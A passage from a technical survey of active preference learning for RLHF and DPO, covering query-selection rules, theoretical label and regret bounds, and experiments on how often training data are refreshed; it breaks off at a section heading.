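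DeltaUCB doesn't always choose a pair like C, because it uses the most optimistic gap. The predictions for B correspond to score gaps of about −2.2, 2.2, −1.4 and 1.4, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.8. All four members predict a gap of 2.9 for C. If the uncertainty about B comes from only one of its responses, DeltaUCB picks C when the tuning constant c is below about 1.6 and B when c is higher.

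It may also be unnecessary to pay for a label that the ensemble can predict. Geng and colleagues' own method avoids this cost entirely. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a much smaller model in the same family and assumes that the large model's response is better. Relying on a predicted label is risky, however, because an ensemble can be confident and wrong.

A large gap matters more when the labelled pair also trains the policy. This is the case in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the labelled pairs form a dataset that other developers can use for DPO. Asghari and colleagues train the policy through a reward model, so they can also use pairs that no one has labelled. Their labeller compares the two responses with the most disagreement. The policy then trains on that pair and on others, including the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, which give it a clear contrast.

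### Spreading comparisons across the feature space

Optimal design, a branch of statistics that predates language models by decades, looks at which kinds of difference past comparisons have covered. Suppose the last layer of a reward model multiplies each feature of a response by a learned weight and adds up the results. Let z be the list of differences between the two responses' features, and p the probability that the first response wins. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their 2026 survey, one comparison then adds

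p(1 − p) z zᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix, M, which describes how precisely the data determine the weights. D-optimal design chooses comparisons that make the determinant of M as large as possible, and so makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. The gain from one more comparison is

ln(1 + p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z)

A program can compute this for each candidate without recalculating the determinant.

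Consider a reward model with two features, length and formality. Past comparisons have contributed 10 units of information about the weight for length and 1 about the weight for formality. Two new pairs of responses each have p = 0.5. One pair differs by one unit of length and the other by one unit of formality. The gain is 0.025 for the length pair and 0.223 for the formality pair, which is about nine times as large.

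This approach is much like ensemble disagreement. The term zᵀM⁻¹z is approximately the variance of the estimated score gap, so it is small for pairs on which a good ensemble would agree. The factor p(1 − p) then lowers the value of pairs with a predictable winner. As two responses become more different in the same way, the information from comparing them rises until the better one wins about 92 per cent of the time, then falls because the answer becomes too predictable.

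To use the exact formula, a learner needs an estimate of p, which depends on the weights it is trying to learn. Several earlier methods avoid this with a linear approximation that omits the factor p(1 − p). Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the resulting designs may not be optimal. Without the factor, a rule keeps selecting larger contrasts even when the answer is obvious. Their method keeps the factor and updates the estimate as labels arrive. The theory assumes that the features stay fixed, so it applies most directly to training a new final layer on an existing model.

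### Scores computed from the policy

DPO has no separate reward model, so methods built on it often compute selection scores from the policy. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combine two such scores. The first is the policy's predictive entropy for a prompt, which they estimate by sampling N responses:

entropy ≈ −(1/N) × sum of ln π(response)

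The entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. It also tends to be higher for prompts with long answers, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

The second score is the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, which DPO defines through the change in each response's probability since the start of training:

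margin = |β ln[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β ln[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]|

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a large batch of prompts and keep those with the highest entropy.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each remaining prompt.
3. Send the pairs with the largest margins to the labeller.
4. Add the answers to the earlier ones, train with DPO from the starting model, and repeat.

Muldrew and colleagues argue for asking about pairs that the policy already ranks confidently, because a confident mistake produces a large correction. DPO multiplies each update by a weight that depends on the margin. With a margin of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the labeller disagrees with the policy's ranking and 0.05 if the labeller agrees. With a margin of zero, it is 0.5 either way.

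This argument holds only if the labeller disagrees with the policy's confident rankings more than half the time. Otherwise, the weight for a confidently ranked pair, averaged over both possible answers, does not exceed 0.5. Muldrew and colleagues expect frequent mistakes early in training, but even a policy that ranked pairs at random would be wrong only half the time, for an average weight of 0.5. Restarting from the original model weakens the argument further, because all implicit rewards are zero there and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. A large margin may still be useful because it often indicates a real difference in quality, as in pair C.

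Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVEDPO*, apply the geometry of optimal design to the policy's own parameters. For each response, they compute the gradient of the implicit reward, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect it. If g is the difference between the two responses' gradients, the selection score is

√(gᵀV⁻¹g)

where V is the sum of ggᵀ over the pairs already selected. The score is high when a pair would pull the parameters in a direction that earlier pairs have rarely covered. Because the gradients belong to the policy in training, two different policies can receive different questions from the same pool. The score has no equivalent of p(1 − p), so it doesn't directly penalise an obvious answer.

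A full gradient has one number for each model parameter, which makes the raw score impractical. Lin and colleagues use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and reduces each gradient to 1 or 2 per cent of its full size. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that still leaves around 100 million numbers for each pair, so they multiply the gradient by a random matrix to compress it to, for example, 8,192 numbers. This approximately preserves the angles and distances between gradients. Finally, they scale every gradient to the same length, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses.

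### Choosing which prompts need a label

Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues choose a pair of responses for every prompt, however confident the reward model is about that prompt. AERO also decides which prompts are worth asking about. In each round, it does the following:

1. **Generate.** The current policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. **Vote.** Each of the ensemble's 20 heads votes for its favourite response to the prompt.
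3. **Score.** AERO calculates the vote entropy, −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of votes for each response. A unanimous vote scores 0, and a split of 10, 5 and 5 scores 1.04.
4. **Divide.** A threshold separates the prompts into a high-entropy group and a low-entropy group.
5. **Ask about the high-entropy group.** A randomly chosen head supplies its favourite response. AERO pairs this with the response for which the heads disagree most about the score gap, after removing pairs that fail the ambiguity filter. The labeller then compares the two.
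6. **Label the low-entropy group automatically.** AERO finds the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is furthest from 0.5 and records the predicted winner as a synthetic label.
7. **Train.** The policy learns from both kinds of label, and the reward ensemble learns only from the labeller's answers.

The threshold comes from Otsu's method, which Nobuyuki Otsu devised in 1979 to separate the light and dark parts of an image. It tries every possible dividing point and chooses the one that maximises

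(share below) × (share above) × (difference between the two groups' averages)²

Otsu's method would divide vote entropies of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 between 0.2 and 0.7. The threshold adapts to each batch, so nobody has to decide in advance what share of prompts to label. In AERO's main experiment, the share sent towards the labeller ranged from 19 to 66 per cent after the first eight rounds. But Otsu's method compares prompts only with others in the same batch, so it would also divide a batch in which the heads agreed about nearly everything. Singhal and colleagues set no minimum entropy to prevent this, though they saw no batch in which all the prompts fell on one side of the threshold.

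Vote entropy can be high even when the choice doesn't matter. If the two best responses are paraphrases of each other, for example, the heads may split their votes evenly between them. The ambiguity filter should then remove that pair, but AERO may still use a label on the prompt by comparing one of the paraphrases with another response.

Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of the "confident" synthetic labels and found that only 76.4 per cent matched the simulated labeller's choice. AERO therefore does not train the reward ensemble on them. If the heads trained on their own predictions, they would grow more certain of existing mistakes, and the disagreement that guides the next round of questions would shrink without good reason.

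### Choosing whom to ask

The value of a comparison can also depend on who makes it. Liu and colleagues' dual method multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor, b, that depends on both the labeller and the topic, since someone may be good at judging answers about economics but not music. A comparison then contributes b² p(1 − p) zzᵀ to the information matrix, where p is the probability that this labeller picks the first response. The algorithm looks for the best combination of question and labeller.

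A less reliable labeller can be the better choice when the gap between two responses' scores is large. Suppose a careful labeller has b = 2 and a careless one has b = 0.5. If the true score gap is 1, the factor b² p(1 − p) is 0.42 for the careful labeller and 0.06 for the careless one, so the careful labeller's answer contains about seven times as much information. If the gap is 4, the factors are 0.0013 and 0.026, and the careless labeller's answer contains about 20 times as much. At that gap, the careful labeller would almost never choose the worse response, whereas the careless one would choose it about 12 per cent of the time, and over many comparisons that error rate can be used to estimate the gap. To benefit from this, a learner must know how careless the labeller is. Liu and colleagues treat the reliability factors as known in their theory and estimate them from earlier labels in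 practice.

Other methods first pick the most useful query and then the person likely to label it best. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes several of these. This approach is simpler, but it would send both questions in the example to the careful labeller. In 2011, Wallace and colleagues also chose the query first, but they then picked the expert at random, with probabilities that could be set to share the work fairly. Their method was for experts who are paid whether or not they have anything to label.

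A reliability factor also assumes that everyone is trying to report the same underlying scores. Someone whose values differ from the majority's will often choose the response with the lower shared score, and the formula will count those choices as errors. A rule that favours reliable answers may then select that person less and less. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists related decisions for developers, such as whether labellers should represent the wider population and whether to remove those who give too many unexpected answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a selection rule should choose which person or language model to ask. It cites work by van der Meer and colleagues that balances labellers' perspectives.

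Mixing labellers may also make it harder to choose good questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced answers to test selection methods built for a single labeller. None did better than its random counterpart, although the test didn't isolate the cause.

### Avoiding near-duplicates in a batch

Labelling teams usually work through queries in batches, because retraining the reward model after every answer would be slow. Any rule that scores each pair separately can then fill a batch with redundant queries. For example, if the reward model has high uncertainty about whether people like apologies, all 64 pairs in a batch may test apologies, and most of the answers will add little to the first few.

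Lin and colleagues deal with this by updating V after each selection, before the pair is labelled, which is possible because V depends on the pairs' gradients and not on the labels. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix, so that every pair scores 1. After a pair is selected, a duplicate of it scores 0.71. If that is selected too, a third copy scores 0.58. A pair whose gradient points in an unrelated direction still scores 1. D-optimal design has a similar effect, since each selected comparison adds to M and reduces the gain from others like it.

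Ensemble disagreement doesn't adjust in this way, because the heads' predictions stay the same until they train on new answers. Asghari and colleagues take only one pair from each prompt, and all their prompts are different. That prevents exact repetition, but 64 different prompts can still lead to the same question about apologies. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh proposed addressing this more directly by grouping similar candidates into clusters and asking about one from each. Later work by Bıyık and colleagues used determinantal point processes, which choose a whole batch at random but make sets of dissimilar queries more likely than sets of similar ones.

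## What theorems guarantee about adaptive queries

A selection score ranks the available questions, but it doesn't show how many labels a team will need or how good the resulting policy will be. Theorists prove results about both, mostly worst-case bounds, by studying a simplified labelling loop called the contextual dueling bandit.

### The contextual dueling bandit

This is the dueling bandit problem that rules such as double Thompson sampling address, with a prompt x added as context. The possible responses are the arms. In each round, the learner picks two responses, y₁ and y₂, and decides whether to ask for a label. Most theorems assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Many also assume, as optimal design does, that the score r(x, y) is linear, meaning a weighted sum of d known features.

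Theorists measure success in three main ways:

- **Regret** is the reward lost while learning. Over T rounds, it is the sum of r(x, best response) − r(x, y₁), if y₁ is the response that counts.
- **The suboptimality gap** is how far the final policy's reward falls short of the best policy's.
- **Query complexity** is the number of pairs for which the learner asks for a label.

Some papers average the suboptimality gap over prompts, and others use the gap on the worst prompt. A policy that answers 99 prompts perfectly and loses 2 points on the hundredth has an average gap of 0.02 and a worst-case gap of 2.

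### Random prompts and a limited budget

Developers often draw prompts at random from a pool. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which this fails. The pool has 10,000 prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always 9.2 points better. For 9,999 prompts, the first response's features minus the second's equal (1, 0). For the remaining prompt, the difference is (−0.5, 0.87). The true weights are 18.4 × (0.5, 0.87).

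A team that labels 100 random prompts has at least a 98 per cent chance of missing the odd prompt and seeing the first response win every time. In that case, the best-fitting weights of the permitted size are 18.4 × (1, 0). These rank the odd prompt's responses in the wrong order, and the policy loses 9.2 points on that prompt. The average loss over the pool is less than 0.001 points, so the result matters mainly to teams that care about rare prompts.

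The algorithm that Das and colleagues propose, APO (Active Preference Optimization), would query the odd prompt no later than its second question. It picks the prompt and pair whose score gap is most uncertain, as measured by √(zᵀM⁻¹z) from optimal design, with a small constant added to the diagonal of M. They prove that its worst-case gap shrinks roughly as

d√(κ/T)

where κ is one over the smallest slope that the logistic curve σ can have in the problem. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many labels. But in the example κ is about 100 million, so √(κ/T) alone is 1,000 after 100 labels, although no policy could lose more than 9.2 points. APO would do well here, but its theorem doesn't show it.

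### Deciding when not to ask

APO labels every pair it picks. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, study a learner that receives prompts from outside and can skip the label. Their algorithm, APPO (Active Proximal Policy Optimization), works as follows:

1. Draw one response at random as a baseline.
2. Estimate how far each other response beats it, add an allowance for uncertainty, and pick the response with the highest total.
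3. If the uncertainty about this pair is below a threshold, use the response without asking.
4. Otherwise, draw a response from the current policy instead, ask for a comparison with the baseline, and make responses with high totals more probable.

Let Δ be the smallest nonzero gap, across all prompts, between the best response and any other. Ji and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is at most of order d²/Δ². Neither bound grows with the number of rounds, because once the uncertainty is well below Δ, the learner no longer chooses a worse response over the best one.

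The threshold depends on Δ, which nobody knows in advance, so Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values. A large pool will probably contain a prompt with two responses of nearly equal quality, which makes Δ very small and the bounds very large.

### Why a large reward range is expensive

The bounds for APO and APPO both get worse as the logistic curve flattens. If two responses differ by 10 points, the worse one wins with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), or about once in 22,000 comparisons. The curve's slope there is 0.000045, compared with 0.25 for an even match.

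Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, express the consequence as

error in the reward gap ≈ error in the win probability / slope

An error of 0.002 percentage points in the win probability changes the estimated reward gap by about 0.4 when the true gap is 10, but by only 0.00008 when it is zero. The slope of the win-probability curve shrinks roughly as exp(−R), where R is the range of possible rewards, so a bound that divides by the slope grows exponentially with R.

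How much a team learns about a new response depends heavily on which response it is compared with. Suppose three responses have scores of 0, 10 and 11. If the team compares each of the two good responses with the bad one 1,000 times, both will probably win every time, and the team won't know which is better. If it compares the two good responses with each other, the better one should win 73 per cent of the time, and thirty such comparisons would put it ahead about 99 times in 100.

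### Adding an exploration bonus to DPO

A learner must also find the good responses. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* proves that online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, can fail to find them. In an example with only two responses, the policy can stay at least 0.125 below the best value of the penalised objective for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and 134,000 for β = 0.01. The starting policy almost never writes the better response, so the data lack coverage even though they are all on-policy.

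The paper's algorithm, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy. After each label it minimises

DPO loss + α × sum of log π(starting policy's responses)

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term lowers the probability of responses that the starting policy wrote, which leaves more for others. This applies a principle called optimism: when the data allow several views of the world, act on the most hopeful one. If a rare response turns out to be good, the policy has found something better. If it is bad, the label shows that, and the DPO loss pushes its probability back down.

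XPO's guarantee doesn't require the starting policy to cover good responses or assume linear rewards. But Chen and colleagues point out that the number of labels it requires still grows exponentially with the reward range. They attribute this to comparing the current policy's responses with the starting policy's. As the policy improves, its responses win almost every time, as in the comparison of 10 and 11 with 0.

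### Replacing the opponent

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, runs in about R stages. In each stage, the current policy generates one response and a fixed opponent policy generates the other. The bonus favours policies with a high predicted win rate against that opponent. The policy that results from each stage becomes the opponent in the next.

The proof has two parts. If the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy would beat it almost every time. A learner that gets close to that win rate must be clearly better than the opponent, so each stage raises the standard by at least a fixed amount. Once the opponent is good enough that the learner's responses are at most 1 point better, the reward shortfall is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability, with no exponential factor.

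The total number of labels needed for a shortfall of ε is of order dR⁷/ε², ignoring logarithms. This is polynomial in R, but the power is high. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Ignoring constants, R⁷ does not drop below eᴿ until R exceeds about 21.5, where the worse response would win about once in 2 billion comparisons. The theorem is therefore better evidence for changing the opponent than for any particular saving in labels.

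Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that the exponential cost is a real weakness of earlier algorithms, at least in constructed cases, and not just a product of loose proofs. They give one example for each of two ways to choose pairs:

- **Both responses come from the current policy**, as in VPO, another algorithm with an optimistic bonus. Response A is worth 1 point, and B and C are worth 0. If the first comparison happens to leave out A, the learner is unsure how B and C compare with A, and the bonus favours both of them. But it then keeps comparing B with C, which reveals nothing about A. With at least a 16 per cent chance, the policy stays half a point short for up to ½ exp(R/β) rounds.
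- **One response comes from the starting policy**, as in XPO. That policy nearly always writes a bad response, which loses to both of the good ones. The labels can't show that one good response is 2 points better than the other. With some small but fixed probability, this can also last for exponentially many rounds.

Li and Yan address this problem by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous version, and by measuring optimism relative to the current policy. The regret then grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on the reward range and the number of responses. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, close to the usual 0.5.

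Chen and colleagues had already presented SE-POPO as the first algorithm that needs a number of labels polynomial in the reward range. Li and Yan describe their algorithm as the first, to their knowledge, with regret polynomial in all the model's parameters. However, they prove this bound only for a problem without prompts in which the learner treats every response separately, and a language model has far too many possible responses for that.

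### Do the bonuses encourage exploration?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, object to the theory behind several of these bonuses. In the version they criticise, the reward model receives a bonus for the highest penalised reward that any policy could achieve. They prove that, with the usual KL penalty, this bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus.

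Adding 5 points to every response's score raises the bonus by 5 but leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the fit to the labels and the best policy stay the same. The reward model can therefore get a larger bonus without scoring any response higher relative to the others. Li and colleagues show that with some other penalties in place of KL, the bonus favours responses that the starting policy already writes often.

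The objection doesn't apply to every version. The formula that Li and Yan analyse subtracts the average reward under a fixed policy, so adding 5 points to every reward no longer helps. If that fixed policy is the starting policy, the formula reduces to XPO's added term. Li and colleagues likewise find that the bonuses in the working code of XPO and VPO fit their General Exploratory Bonus, a family of formulas that most strongly encourage responses the starting policy rarely produces. One formula in the family penalises the average probability that the new policy gives to the starting policy's responses.

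This treats rarity as a stand-in for uncertainty, although a response may be rare because it is plainly bad. The gains were small on ordinary prompts. With Llama 3 8B and a simulated labeller, three versions of the bonus had win rates of 74.3 to 75.0 per cent, compared with 73.1 per cent for DPO. Li and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. With the bonus, it solved an average of 62 to 63 per cent of test problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 57 per cent without it. This fits the theory, which predicts the largest benefit where good responses are rare.

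### Concentrating on near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set the learner a different goal, which is to predict the better response in every pair of a fixed pool. A pair is settled once its confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the score gap, excludes zero. Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. A rule based on uncertainty alone asks about the first pair, but its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest

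half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

Their other algorithm comes with an instance-dependent bound, meaning one that reflects the actual gaps in the pool. Its leading term is the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing labels among the pairs, of

largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z / (true gap)²

where M is now the information matrix per label. Easy pairs contribute little because their gaps are large. In one example, d pairs each depend on a separate feature. All have a gap of 1 except the last, whose gap is ε. An uncertainty-only rule needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and the near-tie rule needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

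Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method with the same reliability. Their leading term is within a constant factor of this bound, but the factor depends on the largest gap in the pool. It is about 3 when the largest gap is 3 and about 2,750 when the largest gap is 10. The proof also requires the algorithm to collect a second set of labels for the pairs it has chosen, because its confidence intervals don't hold for adaptively selected data.

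The goal itself is open to question. If two responses differ by 0.01 points, it takes about 40,000 labels just to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.01, and a policy that picks the wrong one loses only 0.01 points. Large-gap rules would avoid such pairs. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should grade all responses well, not just identify the best one, but they leave open how much its accuracy on near-ties improves the final policy.

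### Where language models depart from the assumptions

APO, APPO and the near-tie design all assume fixed features, as does Liu and colleagues' dual method. If training changes the layers that produce those features, an information matrix built from the old features may no longer reflect what the model has learned.

The bounds are also useless as forecasts for models with realistic numbers of features. An 8-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 features in its last layer. With Δ = 0.1, APPO's d²/Δ² is then about 1.7 billion queries. For APO with the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 features, d√(κ/T) is at least 97 points after 250 labels. Yet when Das and colleagues tested a practical version with GPT-2 on film reviews, a reward model trained on 250 selected comparisons was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random ones. The labels came from a sentiment classifier, which is easy to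 imitate.

The Bradley-Terry formula is least believable for large reward gaps, where the guarantees weaken exponentially. For a gap of 10, it predicts one upset in 22,000 comparisons. If labellers accidentally mark the wrong response once in 100 comparisons, the gap estimated from the data will be only about 4.6. Such errors make very large gaps look smaller, but they also violate the proofs' assumption that labels follow the formula.

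SE-POPO's proof assumes instead that the win probability is a linear function of known features, although Chen and colleagues extend it to more general functions. Their experiments ran for only three rounds and used a simplified bonus, because generating new responses during each update was too slow. On held-out prompts with a simulated labeller, the win rate was 73.3 per cent for SE-POPO, 73.0 for XPO and 72.4 for DPO. In a separate test of the opponent, which used DPO without a bonus, the win rate after three rounds was 91.2 per cent when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4 when one came from the starting policy. This difference agrees with the theory in direction but is far from exponential.

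Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover ADPO, their practical method for language models. ADPO queries a label when the gap between two implicit rewards is small, and otherwise trains on the policy's own prediction. Muldrew and colleagues do the reverse and prefer large margins. ADPO used 32,000 of 62,000 stored labels and averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, while DPO used all 62,000 and averaged 58.7. Without the predicted labels, ADPO's average fell to about 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 queries. Much of ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on its own predictions, which the theorem doesn't address.

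## Experiments on how often data are refreshed and which optimiser is used

Coverage theory predicts that fresh responses help, but it can't quantify the benefit for a real language model. Measuring it requires experiments that vary either the age of the responses or the optimiser while holding the other fixed. Nearly all such experiments run only the generation loop, without collecting new labels.

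### Why offline training falls behind

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is an early controlled comparison. It used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of people to label response pairs from four public datasets. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, the labels first trained a smaller preference model, which then judged pairs that the policy generated during training. Both groups therefore relied on the same labels, and both used the same optimiser, IPO, a close relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit.

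Online and offline training both eventually overoptimise, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Online training generally did better at a given divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because they searched over settings for those runs but not for the online ones.

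A wider range of responses can't fully explain why online training does better than offline training. To test this explanation, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy got the same responses and labels in a different order, yet it did little better than one trained on the original fixed dataset. The exception was a dataset of Chatbot Arena conversations, where it came close to the online policy. Light shuffling did no harm, so training tolerated responses that were slightly out of date. Online training also seems to help because the policy trains on a response while it is still likely to write something similar.

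Better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When both responses in every pair came from fully trained online policies, offline training on those pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. The offline datasets that worked best had at least one response per pair from the starting model, so the data were on-policy at the beginning of training.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a different conclusion. In their experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also show that, if the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives each response a probability proportional to

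π₀(response) × (frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

This may explain part of the disagreement. If one strong model writes both responses, its general strengths appear equally often in the preferred and rejected responses and cancel out, so the policy learns only what separates that model's better answers from its worse ones. But Tang and colleagues also paired responses from a partly trained policy with those from a fully trained one, and that didn't work well either, so some of the disagreement remains.

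A policy trained with IPO or DPO can act as a classifier by picking whichever of two responses has gained more probability since training began. The offline policies ranked 60 to 70 per cent of the pairs in the original dataset correctly. The most surprising result is that the online policies did no better than chance, yet wrote better responses. Offline training had made the chosen responses less likely and the rejected ones even less so. This lowers the loss but moves probability to responses that nobody has judged, as in the three-response counterexample for DPO.

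Tang and colleagues tested two other changes, which narrowed the online policies' lead but did not remove it. When they replaced IPO with simple imitation of the winning response, the online policies still led except on the Chatbot Arena data. The lead also shrank slowly as policy size increased to 11 billion parameters.

A much larger fixed dataset can sometimes make up for the lack of fresh responses. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on 10,000 existing pairs, and it scored 12.7 on a version of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Adding 10,000 pairs written by the policy and judged by a small ranking model raised the score to 14.6. Training on 100,000 existing pairs, with no fresh ones, gave 14.9. On OpenLLM, a collection of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests, the fresh pairs made no difference, while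 the larger fixed dataset raised the score from 55.3 to 56.0.

### Between never and every update

These experiments compare extremes. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta tested intermediate settings by varying the refresh interval, s, while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A copy of the policy, called the generator, writes a group of responses to each prompt and receives the policy's current parameters every s updates. Athene-RM-8B scores the responses to general instructions, and a program checks the final answers in mathematics. GRPO trains on the whole group, while DPO trains on one pair from it, which in mathematics is a random correct answer and a random incorrect one.

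With s = 1, training is fully online. In the offline run, the generator is the starting model throughout. The instruction-following runs used 1,000 real user prompts and 1,500 updates of 32 prompts each, so a refresh every 10 updates is a refresh every 320 prompts.

The table gives scores in per cent on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with two versions of GPT-4 as judges:

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
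|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO, s = 1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The headings of the two middle columns appear to be swapped in the published version. The order here is based on the form of the error margins and on a second table in the same paper, which gives online DPO's AlpacaEval score under GPT-4o as 62.8 per cent, not 60.1.

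On AlpacaEval with the GPT-4-1106 judge, moving from offline to online DPO added 29.9 points, while online DPO and online GRPO differed by 7.9 points. Averaged over the four columns, refreshing the data added 21.8 points, and DPO led GRPO by 3.2. Neither optimiser was consistently better, since GRPO led by 3.9 points on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge.

Refreshing the data much less often than every update (s = 1) still gave most of the benefit. In three columns, refreshing every 10 updates achieved between 93 and 97 per cent of the gain from online training. In the last column it achieved only 39 per cent, but refreshing every 5 updates achieved 95 per cent. *CoRe* (2026), which describes a video-search system retrained weekly, reports experience consistent with this pattern.

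The differences were smaller in mathematics, where the table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| Online GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

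On Math500, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points and online GRPO by 0.6. Refreshing the data every 100 updates (6,400 problems) was enough to match fully online training. The standard errors on Math500 are 1.1 to 1.6 points, but they come from sampling 50 answers per problem and don't include variation between training runs, so the ranking of the methods that refresh their data is weak evidence of which is better.

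Lanchantin and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that compares every correct answer with every incorrect one, and another that adds the GRPO loss. Neither made a substantial difference. But raising GRPO's group size from 4 responses to 8 added 2.4 points on Math500, four times the gap between GRPO and DPO.

The larger gain on instruction-following may be partly due to the small number of prompts. Over 1,500 updates, training passed through the same 1,000 prompts about 48 times, so the offline policy had plenty of opportunity to overfit. At that rate, an interval of 100 updates covers about three passes. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training at that interval was too unstable for instruction-following with their settings, although it worked well in mathematics.

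### What the comparison leaves out

The figures of 30 and 8 points come from different comparisons in an incomplete grid of experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO at several refresh intervals but GRPO only at s = 1, because they considered GRPO's updates on old responses poorly understood. The 8 points therefore measure the optimiser's effect only when responses are fresh. The two optimisers also used different KL penalties, with β at 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO in the instruction-following runs.

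The scorer also stayed frozen, and its flaws affected the results. Athene-RM-8B tends to give long answers higher scores, and responses generally grew longer in the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the effect of this bias by adjusting rewards for length when they chose which version of each policy to keep. Online training on instructions improved the qualities that the scorer rewarded, but it reduced mathematical ability, which the scorer didn't measure, and the Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

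All the runs started from one 8-billion-parameter model. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) used a related model, Llama 3 8B, but did include offline GRPO. It trained the model with DPO, GRPO and KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked as good or bad. Each optimiser used either fresh responses or responses that other models had written earlier, and the same reward model scored both. Fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high, so the benefit isn't limited to DPO.

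They then made two changes to each optimiser:

- **A moving reference.** The reference model, which normally stays fixed, regularly becomes a copy of the policy from the previous update.
- **Earlier clipping.** The ratio between each token's probability under the policy and under the reference must stay between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss.

With both changes, policies trained on the old responses matched those trained on fresh ones. GRPO run this way was more than six times as fast as online GRPO. Most of the improvement came from the moving reference. Liu and colleagues derive the changes from prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, but they assume without testing that people misjudge model outputs in the same way.

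In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the refreshed DPO runs updated the reference model but the offline run didn't, so the 5-point gain may not be due to fresh responses alone. This doesn't affect the 30-point gain in instruction following, where all the runs kept the reference model fixed.

The performance of the *Humanline* method also depends on which old responses it uses. It performed significantly worse on the quarter of the data to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, where the typical token had a probability of between 36 and 70 per cent. The changes thus work best on responses similar to what the policy would write.

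### GRPO with 1,024 updates per refresh

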